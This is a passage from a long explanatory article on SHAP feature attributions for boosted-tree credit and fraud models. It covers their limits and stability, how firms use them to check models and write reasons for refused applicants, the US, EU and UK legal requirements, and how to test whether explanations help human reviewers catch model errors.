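The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have the same attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's outputs for background cases far from the applicant, and the proof can set those outputs freely. The theorem therefore requires background cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to include these constructions, as neural networks usually are. The theorem as stated doesn't cover boosted trees, because their output changes in steps and the proof uses connected straight lines.

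But the same problem is easy to produce with steps. Suppose three models use only the debt-to-income ratio, the applicant's ratio is 40 per cent, and the background consists of two borrowers with ratios of 20 and 60 per cent.

| Log-odds of default at a ratio of | 20% | 35% | 40% | 60% | Contribution at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
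| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

Reducing the ratio to 35 per cent would lower the risk score in model A, raise it in model B and leave it unchanged in model C. The contribution is the same in all three. A monotone constraint would rule out model B, but the attribution still wouldn't distinguish A from C.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which may not describe real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on standard datasets and used SHAP to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The predictions were close to random guessing in accuracy. SHAP also did poorly at identifying features to which the output was sensitive. On simple tabular data, methods that use only small changes around the case could do better. The experiments didn't include boosted trees.

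An importance ranking is an even weaker guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the score. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that the most important feature can have no overall direction, for example when very low and very high values raise the score by similar amounts.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, by changing the feature and scoring the case again. With boosted trees, scoring twenty alternative ratios takes a few hundredths of a second at most. Rescoring also measures the effect of changing a feature, which can differ from that feature's share of the gap between two scores. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, compared an applicant refused home equity credit with one the model accepted. Tree by tree, the share of revolving credit in use accounted for 2.26 of the 2.73 difference in log-odds. Changing that feature alone moved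 the score by only 1.11, because many of the trees also depended on other features.

An applicant may also be unable to make the change. In Luzio's example, closing the gap would also have required the average age of the applicant's accounts to rise from 38 months to 74. One established method found changes that would reverse the model's decision for 98 per cent of refused applicants in this dataset. When Luzio allowed only changes that a person could make, the share fell to 37 per cent.

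### Different reasons from equally accurate models

If the software had broken the tie in the payday example the other way, the tree would have tested the ratio instead. All eight borrowers' scores would have stayed the same, but the leading reason would have been debts rather than payday loans. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity, meaning that equally good models reach the same decision about a case using different features. It cautions that a difference in attributions is evidence of this but doesn't prove it.

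Boosting makes such accidents larger. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that a feature used in an early tree keeps a slight advantage over a correlated feature in explaining the remaining error. Later trees tend to choose it again, so credit builds up on whichever feature happened to come first. Adding trees doesn't help. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, a very large model with about 15,000 trees had a stability of 0.938, where 1 means identical rankings in every run. The usual procedure of picking the best single model scored 0.958, and averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models scored about 0.977.

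The same researchers prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) that no ranking of correlated features can at once match every model's own ranking, stay the same after retraining, and always place one feature above the other. If one good model relies more on the payday loan and another more on the ratio, any fixed order contradicts one of them. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

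Their solution is to average SHAP values over 25 or more models and report ties where the features are interchangeable. On its own, this gives a stable explanation of a model that the lender doesn't use. But Shapley values are linear, so the averaged contributions are exact for a model that averages the log-odds of all 25. A lender could deploy that combined model and give reasons that are both stable and faithful, using about 25 times as much computation.

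Credit data suggest that the main reasons are often steadier than these results might imply. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. The credit limit was the most important of 79 columns in 96 models and second in the other four. The middle of the ranking varied much more. One column, which recorded whether the customer was carrying a balance in August 2005, ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st.

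Those rankings are for the whole table, and a customer's own reasons could vary more. Sudjianto and Burakov measured this more directly. They refitted their simulated credit model with LightGBM and CatBoost, which were as accurate as XGBoost, and compared the leading reason for each declined applicant. The leading reason matched XGBoost's for 94 to 97 per cent of applicants. A lender with 10,000 refusals would therefore give 300 to 600 people a different main reason if it switched software. The reasons were six broad groups of features. Narrower reasons would probably change more often, because correlated columns within a group could swap places.

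In this simulation, changing the comparison group altered far more reasons than changing the software did. A lender that wants consistent reasons should therefore settle on a comparison group before spending money on averaging dozens of models.

### Questions that need another method

Analysts can safely use an attribution to answer questions about one model, one case and one set of background cases. For other questions, they need a new score, a new model or new data.

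| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which features account for the gap between this score and the average of these background cases? | An attribution, with its filling method and background data stated |
| Would the score change if the lender corrected the applicant's income? | Score the corrected application |
| What could the applicant change to be approved? | Search for a counterfactual, limited to changes the applicant can make |
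| Does the lender need the postcode column? | Refit the model without it and test both models on later applicants |
| Would an equally accurate model give the same reason? | Refit the model several times and compare the reasons |
| Would helping borrowers pay off debts prevent defaults? | Run an experiment that offers help to a random selection |

An attribution can't show whether a model would be less accurate if it were trained without postcodes. The existing model might rely heavily on them, but a new one could do just as well without them if other columns contain the same information. Blanking the postcode column in the existing model's input wouldn't answer the question either, because XGBoost sends missing values down branches it learned during training.

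### Why a wrong score can have a sensible explanation

Loans A, B and C have identical records, with a high debt-to-income ratio and a short time in the job. Each model in the worked examples gives them the same score, and TreeSHAP gives them the same contributions. A and B defaulted, but C was repaid. The lender could not have told from C's attribution that this would happen, because TreeSHAP calculates it only from the model, the applicant's record and the background data.

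A fairly accurate model will make many mistakes of this kind, in which it applies a pattern that is usually right to a case that is an exception. A reviewer who asks whether a high ratio is a sensible reason to expect a default is checking the pattern, but the mistake is in applying it to this person.

Judging scores by how plausible their explanations look can even lead reviewers to trust the wrong ones. In the three-tree model, a high ratio and a long time in the job both raise D's risk. A long time in the job seems a bad reason to raise risk, so a careful reviewer might discount the score, but D defaulted. Only the high ratio raises C's risk, and few reviewers would question that.

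An attribution can still help expose a mistake if the reviewer can use information that the model lacks. For example, the tree treats an applicant as heavily indebted when the ratio is missing. A large contribution from the blank field would show the reviewer that the score depends on a missing figure, and the reviewer could then ask the applicant for it. Similarly, a large contribution from income might prompt the reviewer to look at the payslip, which could reveal a typing error. But the contribution would be just as large if the recorded income were correct, so the reviewer has to check the payslip to find out.

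## How firms use attributions: model checks, review queues and reasons for customers

Firms use attributions to check models, to brief reviewers and to tell customers why they were refused. Attributions are probably most useful for checking models, because a developer who sees a suspicious number can follow it up with another test. Lenders in the United States and the EU also have legal duties to explain refusals, but a lender can meet such a duty with a letter without improving the decision.

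### Checking for leaked labels

A developer can start by ranking the columns by the average size of their contributions, ignoring the signs, and looking for any that seem too useful. The usual worry is target leakage. Suppose the lender adds a column to the table of eight loans to count calls from its debt-collection team. Only the four borrowers who defaulted received calls.

Splitting on this column has a gain of 2, four times the gain from the debt-to-income ratio. The first tree gives log-odds of +1 to borrowers who received calls and −1 to the rest, so it ranks the eight loans perfectly. But collection calls happen only after a loan is made, so in live use every applicant would have zero calls and a predicted default probability of 0.27. A lender that accepts applicants below a threshold of one third would approve them all, even though half of its past borrowers defaulted.

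Testing the model on later loans wouldn't expose the fault, because staff have already recorded the calls for those loans too. The ranking would expose it, because it attributes the predictions entirely to the calls. The developer then has to find out when staff fill in the column, and remove it if they do so after the lending decision. Gain would have revealed this leak just as well as Shapley values. Leaks are harder to spot when the same information is spread over ten columns and none of them stands out.

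### Checking for wrong signs

A developer can also plot each case's contribution from a feature against the feature's value. The earlier TreeSHAP example used a tree that gave −0.5 for a low ratio, 1.5 for a high ratio with a short time in the job, and 0.5 for a high ratio with a long time. With independent filling, time in the job makes these contributions:

| Time in job | Debt-to-income ratio | Loans | Contribution of time in job |
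|---|---|---|---|
| Short | High | A, B, C | +0.3125 |
| Short | Low | E | +0.0625 |
| Long | High | D | −0.4375 |
| Long | Low | F, G, H | −0.1875 |

A short time in the job always counts against the borrower here, as most lenders would expect. The contributions differ between borrowers with the same time in the job, which is a sign of an interaction with the ratio. But time in the job gets a contribution even for low-ratio borrowers, whose scores wouldn't change if it did. The plot is good for finding suspicious patterns, and the developer should then rescore some cases with the feature changed to see how the model's scores change.

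In the three-tree model, the signs would be reversed, with a long time in the job raising the risk. That could be noise, a real pattern like the one for asthma, or a data error, such as a column that holds the year a job started when the developer expected the number of years in it. The remedy depends on the cause, because a monotone constraint would suppress noise but would only hide a mislabelled column.

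### Watching for drift

Contributions can also show when incoming data have changed in a way that affects the scores. Suppose a tree adds 0.5 to the log-odds for a high or missing debt-to-income ratio and subtracts 0.5 for a low one. If half of the applicants have high ratios, the average contribution is zero. After the lender redesigns its form, a fifth of all applicants, all with low ratios, leave the question blank. Then 70 per cent of applicants get +0.5, the average contribution rises to +0.2, and at a threshold of 0.5 the refusal rate rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

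A simple count of blank fields would have caught this too, but tracking contributions puts all the columns on one scale, so a small change in an important column ranks above a large change in one the model barely uses.

When the outcomes are known, a firm can attribute the model's error, rather than its score, to individual features. Lundberg and colleagues did this in a 2019 paper with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. As a test, they swapped the codes of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap wasn't visible in a chart of the model's total error, but it was visible in a chart of the error attributed to one of the rooms. They also found a fault they hadn't introduced, a period when some records lacked information about general anaesthesia. A hospital knows by the end of the day how long a procedure took, but a lender may wait a year or more to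 learn who defaulted, and until then it can track only each feature's contribution to the score.

All of these checks depend on somebody recognising the fault in the chart, which even experienced data scientists can fail to do.

### What a reviewer sees

In a review queue, software typically shows the score and the case record beside a bar chart of the largest contributions or a few reason codes. For an online purchase with a fraud probability of 70 per cent, the codes might include "delivery address differs from billing address" and "first purchase with this card".

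If the background data are ordinary payments, the reviewer learns nothing new from much of that chart. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.1 per cent has log-odds of about −6.9, while this one has log-odds of 0.85, so the bars must add up to a difference of nearly 8. The total is similar for every other payment in the queue. If the queue takes payments with probabilities between 65 and 74 per cent, for example, their log-odds differ by at most 0.43. The bars therefore mostly explain why the payment is in the queue, and many of the charts may look alike.

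A firm could use other payments from the queue as the background data. The bars would then add up to nearly zero, but they would show what sets this payment apart from the others the reviewer sees that day. The display should also include bars for the features that lower the estimated risk. A list of reason codes usually leaves these out, so the reviewer sees only the reasons to suspect fraud.

The chart can also keep a reviewer from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the address mismatch added 1.2 to the log-odds. A reviewer who notices the mismatch in the order and treats it as new evidence in effect adds another 1.2, which raises the probability from 70 to 89 per cent. If the chart shows that the score already includes the mismatch, the reviewer can concentrate on information the model didn't have, such as a customer's explanation by phone that the parcel is a present for a relative.

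### From contributions to reason codes

Turning an attribution into reasons for a refused customer takes several steps, and the lender has to make a choice at almost every one:

1. Choose a reference group and compute each feature's contribution relative to it.
2. Group columns that describe the same thing.
3. Discard the groups that lowered the risk and rank the others.
4. Keep the largest few.
5. Look up the wording for each one and check it against the applicant's record.

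Here are invented contributions, in log-odds of default, for one refused applicant. The right-hand column compares the applicant with people who only just passed.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| Late payments | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Share of card limits in use | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Number of cards near their limit | +0.30 | +0.10 |
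| Time in job | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Total | +1.70 | +0.70 |

Compared with all applicants, the leading reason is the debt-to-income ratio. If the lender groups the two card columns, card use takes first place with 0.70. Compared with narrow passes, late payments come first whether or not the lender groups the columns, because people who only just passed have debts almost as heavy as this applicant's. The lender could therefore truthfully open the letter with any of three reasons. (Adding up the two card columns is a shortcut that keeps the example simple.)

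The number of reasons a lender gives also matters. When the baseline was applicants who narrowly passed, the ratio contributed only 0.10. A lender that always lists three reasons would still include it, and the applicant might spend a year paying off debts for very little benefit.

An accurate attribution can most easily become a false statement when a firm puts it into words. If an applicant left the debt-to-income ratio blank and the tree treated it as high, the contribution is positive, but "debt-to-income ratio too high" is untrue. "We could not establish your debts" would be accurate, and the applicant could fix the problem with a bank statement. A model might also treat both very few and very many credit accounts as risky. Either produces a positive contribution, so the software must check the applicant's number before choosing "too few accounts" or "too many accounts".

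### Choosing features that people understand

A reason is of little use to a customer who doesn't understand the feature it names. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, dealt with this before training the model. Participants in the US, the UK and Ireland rated how well they understood the features in two tables, one about telecom customers who might leave and one about medical signs of smoking. The algorithm shortlisted the features that predicted the outcome best and kept the five that people understood most easily. A comparison model used the five most predictive features, regardless of how well people understood them.

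Both models were random forests, which average the outputs of many trees, whereas boosting adds them. For ten cases from each model and table, a program computed TreeSHAP values and separated the features that supported the prediction from those that opposed it. It described each number as above or below average, then wrote a sentence that stated the prediction, listed the supporting features in order of size, and mentioned the opposing features as a caveat.

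Participants preferred explanations built on understandable features significantly more often than chance when they compared explanations directly. Those explanations also scored higher on average when participants rated them one at a time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The loss in accuracy was minimal. This is modest evidence that the method makes explanations more pleasant to read. Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether readers could tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

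A lender that copied the wording rule would also need to be careful with "above average". A few high earners can raise the mean income so much that most applicants fall below it. An applicant's ratio can also be above the average for all applicants but match the reference group's, in which case it may contribute almost nothing.

### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give applicants who are refused credit the right to the specific principal reasons for the decision. The lender must either state these reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

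The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a credit score, both close to the mathematics of attributions. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people at or slightly above the pass mark, or compared with all applicants. The two columns of the invented example show these comparisons. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

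For a scorecard, comparing an applicant's points with the average for all applicants is the same calculation as a Shapley value. On the scorecard for the eight loans, a high ratio is worth 15 points and the average is 7.5, so the ratio accounts for 7.5 points of extra risk. A long time in the job is worth 4 points against an average of 2, so it accounts for 2 points. Boosted trees don't have fixed points for each factor, but TreeSHAP is a reasonable way to extend the method to them, although Regulation B doesn't mention TreeSHAP.

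The commentary's other rules restrict how a lender may do this. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. That is a strong argument against attributions that condition on the data, because they can attribute part of a score to a column the model never uses. The lender also can't leave out a principal reason just because customers would find it puzzling, so it has to drop obscure features before training, as Rossberg and colleagues did. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

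If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons given to the customer must come from the officer's assessment, not from the model's attribution, even if the attribution accurately describes the score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once gave lenders more detailed advice about algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that they couldn't use a complex model if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations produced after the fact are approximations, which lenders must be able to check. TreeSHAP's arithmetic is exact, but lenders would still have to check the reference group and the wording.

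In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders couldn't rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons fitted. For example, if a model refused somebody because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still apply, because the circulars only interpreted them. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the US law firm Venable expects federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders must do. Using a third party's model doesn't excuse a lender from the Act, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra about the 2022 circular. A lender that replaces its boosted trees with a supplier's foundation model must therefore still be able to give accurate reasons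 for that model's decisions.

### What European law requires

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

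The EU's highest court ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). According to a summary by MLex, a legal news service, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula wouldn't count as an explanation. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must submit the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The company can't use business secrecy as a reason to withhold the information from that authority or court, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

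An attribution can help with part of this, since it lists the data behind a score and how much each item mattered relative to a reference group. But the court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. An attribution doesn't contain that information, so a lender that wants to follow the suggestion should rescore the application with different values.

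The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision, provided the firm bases it on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes, so a refused borrower could use Article 86. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the right would not extend to a shopper whose payment a fraud model blocked.

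TreeSHAP can't describe the role of the system, because that depends on how the firm uses the score. The lender has to say whether the decision was based on the score alone, or whether the score was used to select the case for review or to advise a loan officer. If an officer refused the application because of something in an interview, that is a main element of the decision, and no attribution will include it.

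It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the original EU AI Act, the article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending law, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that the right has existed since August 2026, and the lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

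The amended law also exempts systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that date. A lender could keep its boosted trees outside these rules by leaving their design largely unchanged, while a foundation model introduced in 2028 would have to comply from the start. This gives lenders another reason to keep their old models, regardless of which model is more accurate or easier to explain.

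### The UK's approach

The FCA has long said that it won't introduce rules specific to AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), updated on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its programmes for testing AI. According to LawFuel, the examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, including the Consumer Duty. LawFuel advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet expectations.

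The Consumer Duty requires firms to communicate in a way their customers can understand. An accurate reason code could fall short if most recipients can't tell what it means, so a lender would benefit from testing its wording on customers. Firms that rely on human review also have to meet the ICO's standard of meaningful involvement. Putting a bar chart beside the score doesn't meet that standard if the reviewer has no time to read it or no authority to disagree.

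### Lawful reasons and better decisions

A letter to a refused customer arrives after the decision and gives only the main reasons against the applicant, while a reviewer who is still deciding needs the evidence on both sides and any warning that a value is missing or doubtful. In the invented example, the applicant's income lowered the risk by 0.20 compared with all applicants. The letter can leave that out, but a loan officer deciding a close case should see it. If a firm reuses its reason codes in the review queue, it saves some work but shows reviewers only the evidence against the applicant.

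Letters can still help correct some mistakes, because they go to the person who knows the facts best. An applicant who has never missed a payment will notice "late payments" at once and can ask the lender to check its records. This only helps when the data is wrong and the reason is specific enough to dispute, so it doesn't help somebody like loan C's borrower, whose record was accurate.

Corrections from customers also reduce false positives, where a safe applicant is rated as risky, but leave false negatives almost untouched. A missing debt can make a risky applicant look safe, but lenders don't have to send reasons to approved borrowers, and few of those borrowers would complain. False negatives usually cost the lender more because they lead to defaults, and a lender that wants to catch them has to rely on its own reviewers.

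## What it means for an explanation to help someone catch an error

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it leads the reviewer to override more of the model's wrong advice without overriding much more of its right advice. Studies that measure only trust, understanding or overall accuracy can miss this, because all three can improve while reviewers catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Feature attributions should help most when the error comes from an input the reviewer can check, and least when the model lacks a relevant fact.

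### Catching errors, over-reliance and under-reliance

A model's advice is the decision, such as refusing a loan, that follows from comparing its score with the firm's threshold. A reviewer catches an error by overriding wrong advice with the right decision. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means overriding right advice.

Some researchers use a narrower definition of over-reliance, under which a loan officer over-relies only by abandoning a correct first opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the officer and the model both misjudged the borrower from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the officer. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the broad definitions and ten took the participant's first opinion into account.

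The narrow definition is better for studying influence, but it requires reviewers to record an opinion before they see the advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) object that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may stick with their first guess. The broad definition is more useful to a lender, since a bad loan costs the same whoever misjudged the borrower first.

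It is also unclear what counts as wrong advice. If researchers grade by outcome, a reviewer should have accepted the model's refusal of loans A and B but overridden it for C, which was repaid, even though all three records are identical. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make this objection with a similar pair of loans. They would call reliance appropriate when the model is expected to do better than the reviewer on that case. This standard is fairer for judging a single decision, but outcomes still work for comparing two large groups of reviewers, because unpredictable defaults should affect both about equally.

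### Measures that miss the point

Trust and satisfaction are attitudes, and a reviewer who likes the charts may accept all of the model's advice, including its mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants recognised errors better with one kind of explanation but preferred and trusted another. Agreement is the share of advice that people accept, whether that advice is right or wrong.

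In another common test, people predict the model's output from an explanation. With attributions, they can do this by adding up the bars, which is how participants reasoned in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). This method works equally well when the model's score is wrong. Bin Rawshan and colleagues defend the test by arguing that people must understand a model before they can work with it effectively, but accurate predictions don't even guarantee understanding. Some participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicted a simulated model's decisions accurately and then described the wrong rule.

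Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 used the accuracy of the final decisions as a measure, but that accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors.

### A worked example with 100 decisions

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the model's advice is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the right advice and 70 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, these rates rise to 95 and 80 per cent.

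| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice overridden | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 | 16 |
| Wrong advice overridden (errors caught) | 6 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 |

With the explanations, the reviewer caught a third fewer errors, and accuracy rose only because the reviewer also rejected less of the correct advice. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped.

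Schoeffer and colleagues' definitions imply a simple formula for the result:

$$\text{correct decisions}=\text{model's correct decisions}+\text{errors caught}-\text{right advice overridden}$$

This gives 80 + 6 − 8 = 78 without explanations and 80 + 4 − 4 = 80 with them. Many researchers hope for complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either alone. To beat the model, a reviewer has to catch more errors than they introduce. This reviewer doesn't do that in either condition, and with explanations only matches the model alone.

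Without explanations, the reviewer does worse than the model, which suggests under-reliance. But 14 of the 22 wrong decisions come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published research and addresses it by separating how often people follow the model from how well they choose when to follow it.

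Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, makes a similar separation. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend it for studying how people detect a model's errors. Let $H$ be the share of wrong advice that the reviewer overrides and $F$ the share of right advice that the reviewer overrides. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

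$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong advice from right, and $c$ measures the reviewer's reluctance to override. With explanations, sensitivity barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.80, while reluctance rises from 0.90 to 1.24. If sensitivity had stayed the same and the reviewer had still overridden four pieces of right advice, the reviewer would have caught 3.7 errors on average instead of 4. The explanations therefore mainly made the reviewer more willing to accept advice, right or wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of accuracy and agreement can miss such a shift.

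Accuracy and error-catching can diverge in real data too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and a model decide separately and a second person settles disagreements. The procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, but did worse than ordinary advice when the model was wrong.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the model recommends approving all 100 applications, and 20 of the borrowers would default. As in the earlier lending example, a default costs £2,000 and turning away a good customer costs £500. Without explanations, the reviewer approves 14 borrowers who default and turns away 8 good customers, which costs 14 × £2,000 + 8 × £500 = £32,000. With explanations, the mistakes cost £34,000, even though more of the decisions are correct. Following the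 model every time would cost £40,000, so the reviewer saves the lender money even when less accurate than the model.

### Can the reviewer verify the advice?

An attribution could draw attention to a faulty input or reveal an absurd reason for the prediction. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung.

They think such revelations are rare, and argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Their main example is a maze. If software only reports that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the software also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most attributions don't allow such a check, because they describe how the model reached its advice. The reason can seem plausible when the advice is wrong, or strange when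 it is right, as with loans C and D. In lending, a person also can't use today's records to verify a prediction about next year's repayments.

Fok and Weld support this with a list of 29 earlier tests. Explanations let people verify the answer in only five of them, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. Almost all of the others fell short of that standard. This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. If explanations had raised the number of errors caught in the worked example from six to eight, with the same eight mistaken overrides, they would have helped the reviewer, but only enough to equal the model.

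Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation computed from the case and the advice can't improve the decisions of an ideal reviewer who already has both. But that reviewer also knows how reliable the advice is for every kind of case, which no loan officer does. A real officer can therefore learn something about the model from an attribution, but not a new fact about the applicant.

### Is checking worth the effort?

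A busy reviewer may not check an AI's advice even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain and accept the advice if checking isn't worth it. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance when tasks were hard and explanations were easy to check, and their maze experiments supported this.

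In money terms, a check is worthwhile if

$$e\,L>k$$

where $e$ is the chance that it exposes an error that would change the decision, $L$ is the loss this avoids and $k$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a loan file contains ten figures, and comparing each with the applicant's documents costs £3 of staff time. One application in 100 contains a typing error that would cost the lender £2,000. Checking all ten figures costs £30 and saves £20 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. If 60 per cent of these errors are in the three figures with the largest contributions, checking only those costs £9 and saves £12. An attribution could make checking pay by showing the reviewer where to look.

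The maze experiments test this theory under favourable conditions. The model was simulated, and whenever its answer was wrong, its explanation contained an illegal move. Anyone who checked the whole path could find the mistake. A SHAP chart for a wrong score has no equivalent of an illegal move, so making the chart easier to read lowers $k$ but may leave $e$ close to zero.

### Two loan applications

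An applicant earns £48,000 a year, but a clerk types £4,800. The model recommends refusal, and income has the largest bar in the chart. The reviewer can therefore find the mistake by checking one payslip instead of the whole file. Both theories predict that the explanation will help, although a simple rule flagging implausibly low salaries would also catch this error.

Now suppose the applicant earns £18,000 and the clerk types £28,000, which is close to the average for the background cases. Income then probably contributes little to the score, and the chart gives the reviewer no reason to open the payslip. The lender approves a loan that the applicant may be unable to repay. Attributions draw attention to values that move the score away from the average, so a reviewer who relies on them can easily miss an error that makes a risky applicant look ordinary.

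A second applicant has just started a permanent, better-paid job, but the lender's table still contains the old salary. The model recommends refusal because of a high debt-to-income ratio. The reason looks sensible, as it did for loan C, so the reviewer needs the letter from the new employer to find the mistake. The chart may then help a little, because the reviewer can see from it that the ratio should be recalculated and the application scored again. But it could also do harm if a reviewer who thinks the new job matters sees a precise list of reasons for refusal and accepts the model's recommendation.

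### What a sound experiment needs

Regulators who want to know whether human oversight works must choose between simple checklists that may be ineffective and tests that take a lot of resources, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A good test of attributions would randomly assign reviewers to four groups.

| What the group sees | What it lets researchers measure |
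|---|---|
| The application | How well people decide alone |
| The application and the advice | The effect of advice without an explanation |
| The application, the advice and the score | Whether the score is enough to show when to doubt the advice |
| All of these and the attribution | What the attribution adds |

The comparison between the last two groups matters most. A default probability just above the threshold is already a sign that the advice may be wrong, so without a score-only group, researchers might credit the attribution with an effect that came from the score. In three of the tests on Fok and Weld's list, people and models achieved complementary performance with explanations, but they also achieved it with only the advice and the model's confidence.

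Every group in the experiment should have the documents a real reviewer would have, including those with facts missing from the model's table. Otherwise the experiment excludes one of the main ways people can catch errors. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could do by choosing between the person's judgement and the model's in each case. If that is hardly better than always following the more accurate of the two, even a perfect explanation could help only a little.

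The errors should come from a real model tested on realistic cases, because errors that researchers invent may be much easier to spot. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated model. Twenty used novices, who may not notice when an explanation gives a reason that a loan officer would find absurd.

Participants also need realistic costs for their mistakes. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to override when the evidence is more than $\beta^*$ times as likely to appear with wrong advice as with right advice:

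$$\beta^*=\frac{\text{share of advice that is right}}{\text{share of advice that is wrong}}\times\frac{\text{cost of overriding right advice}}{\text{cost of accepting wrong advice}}$$

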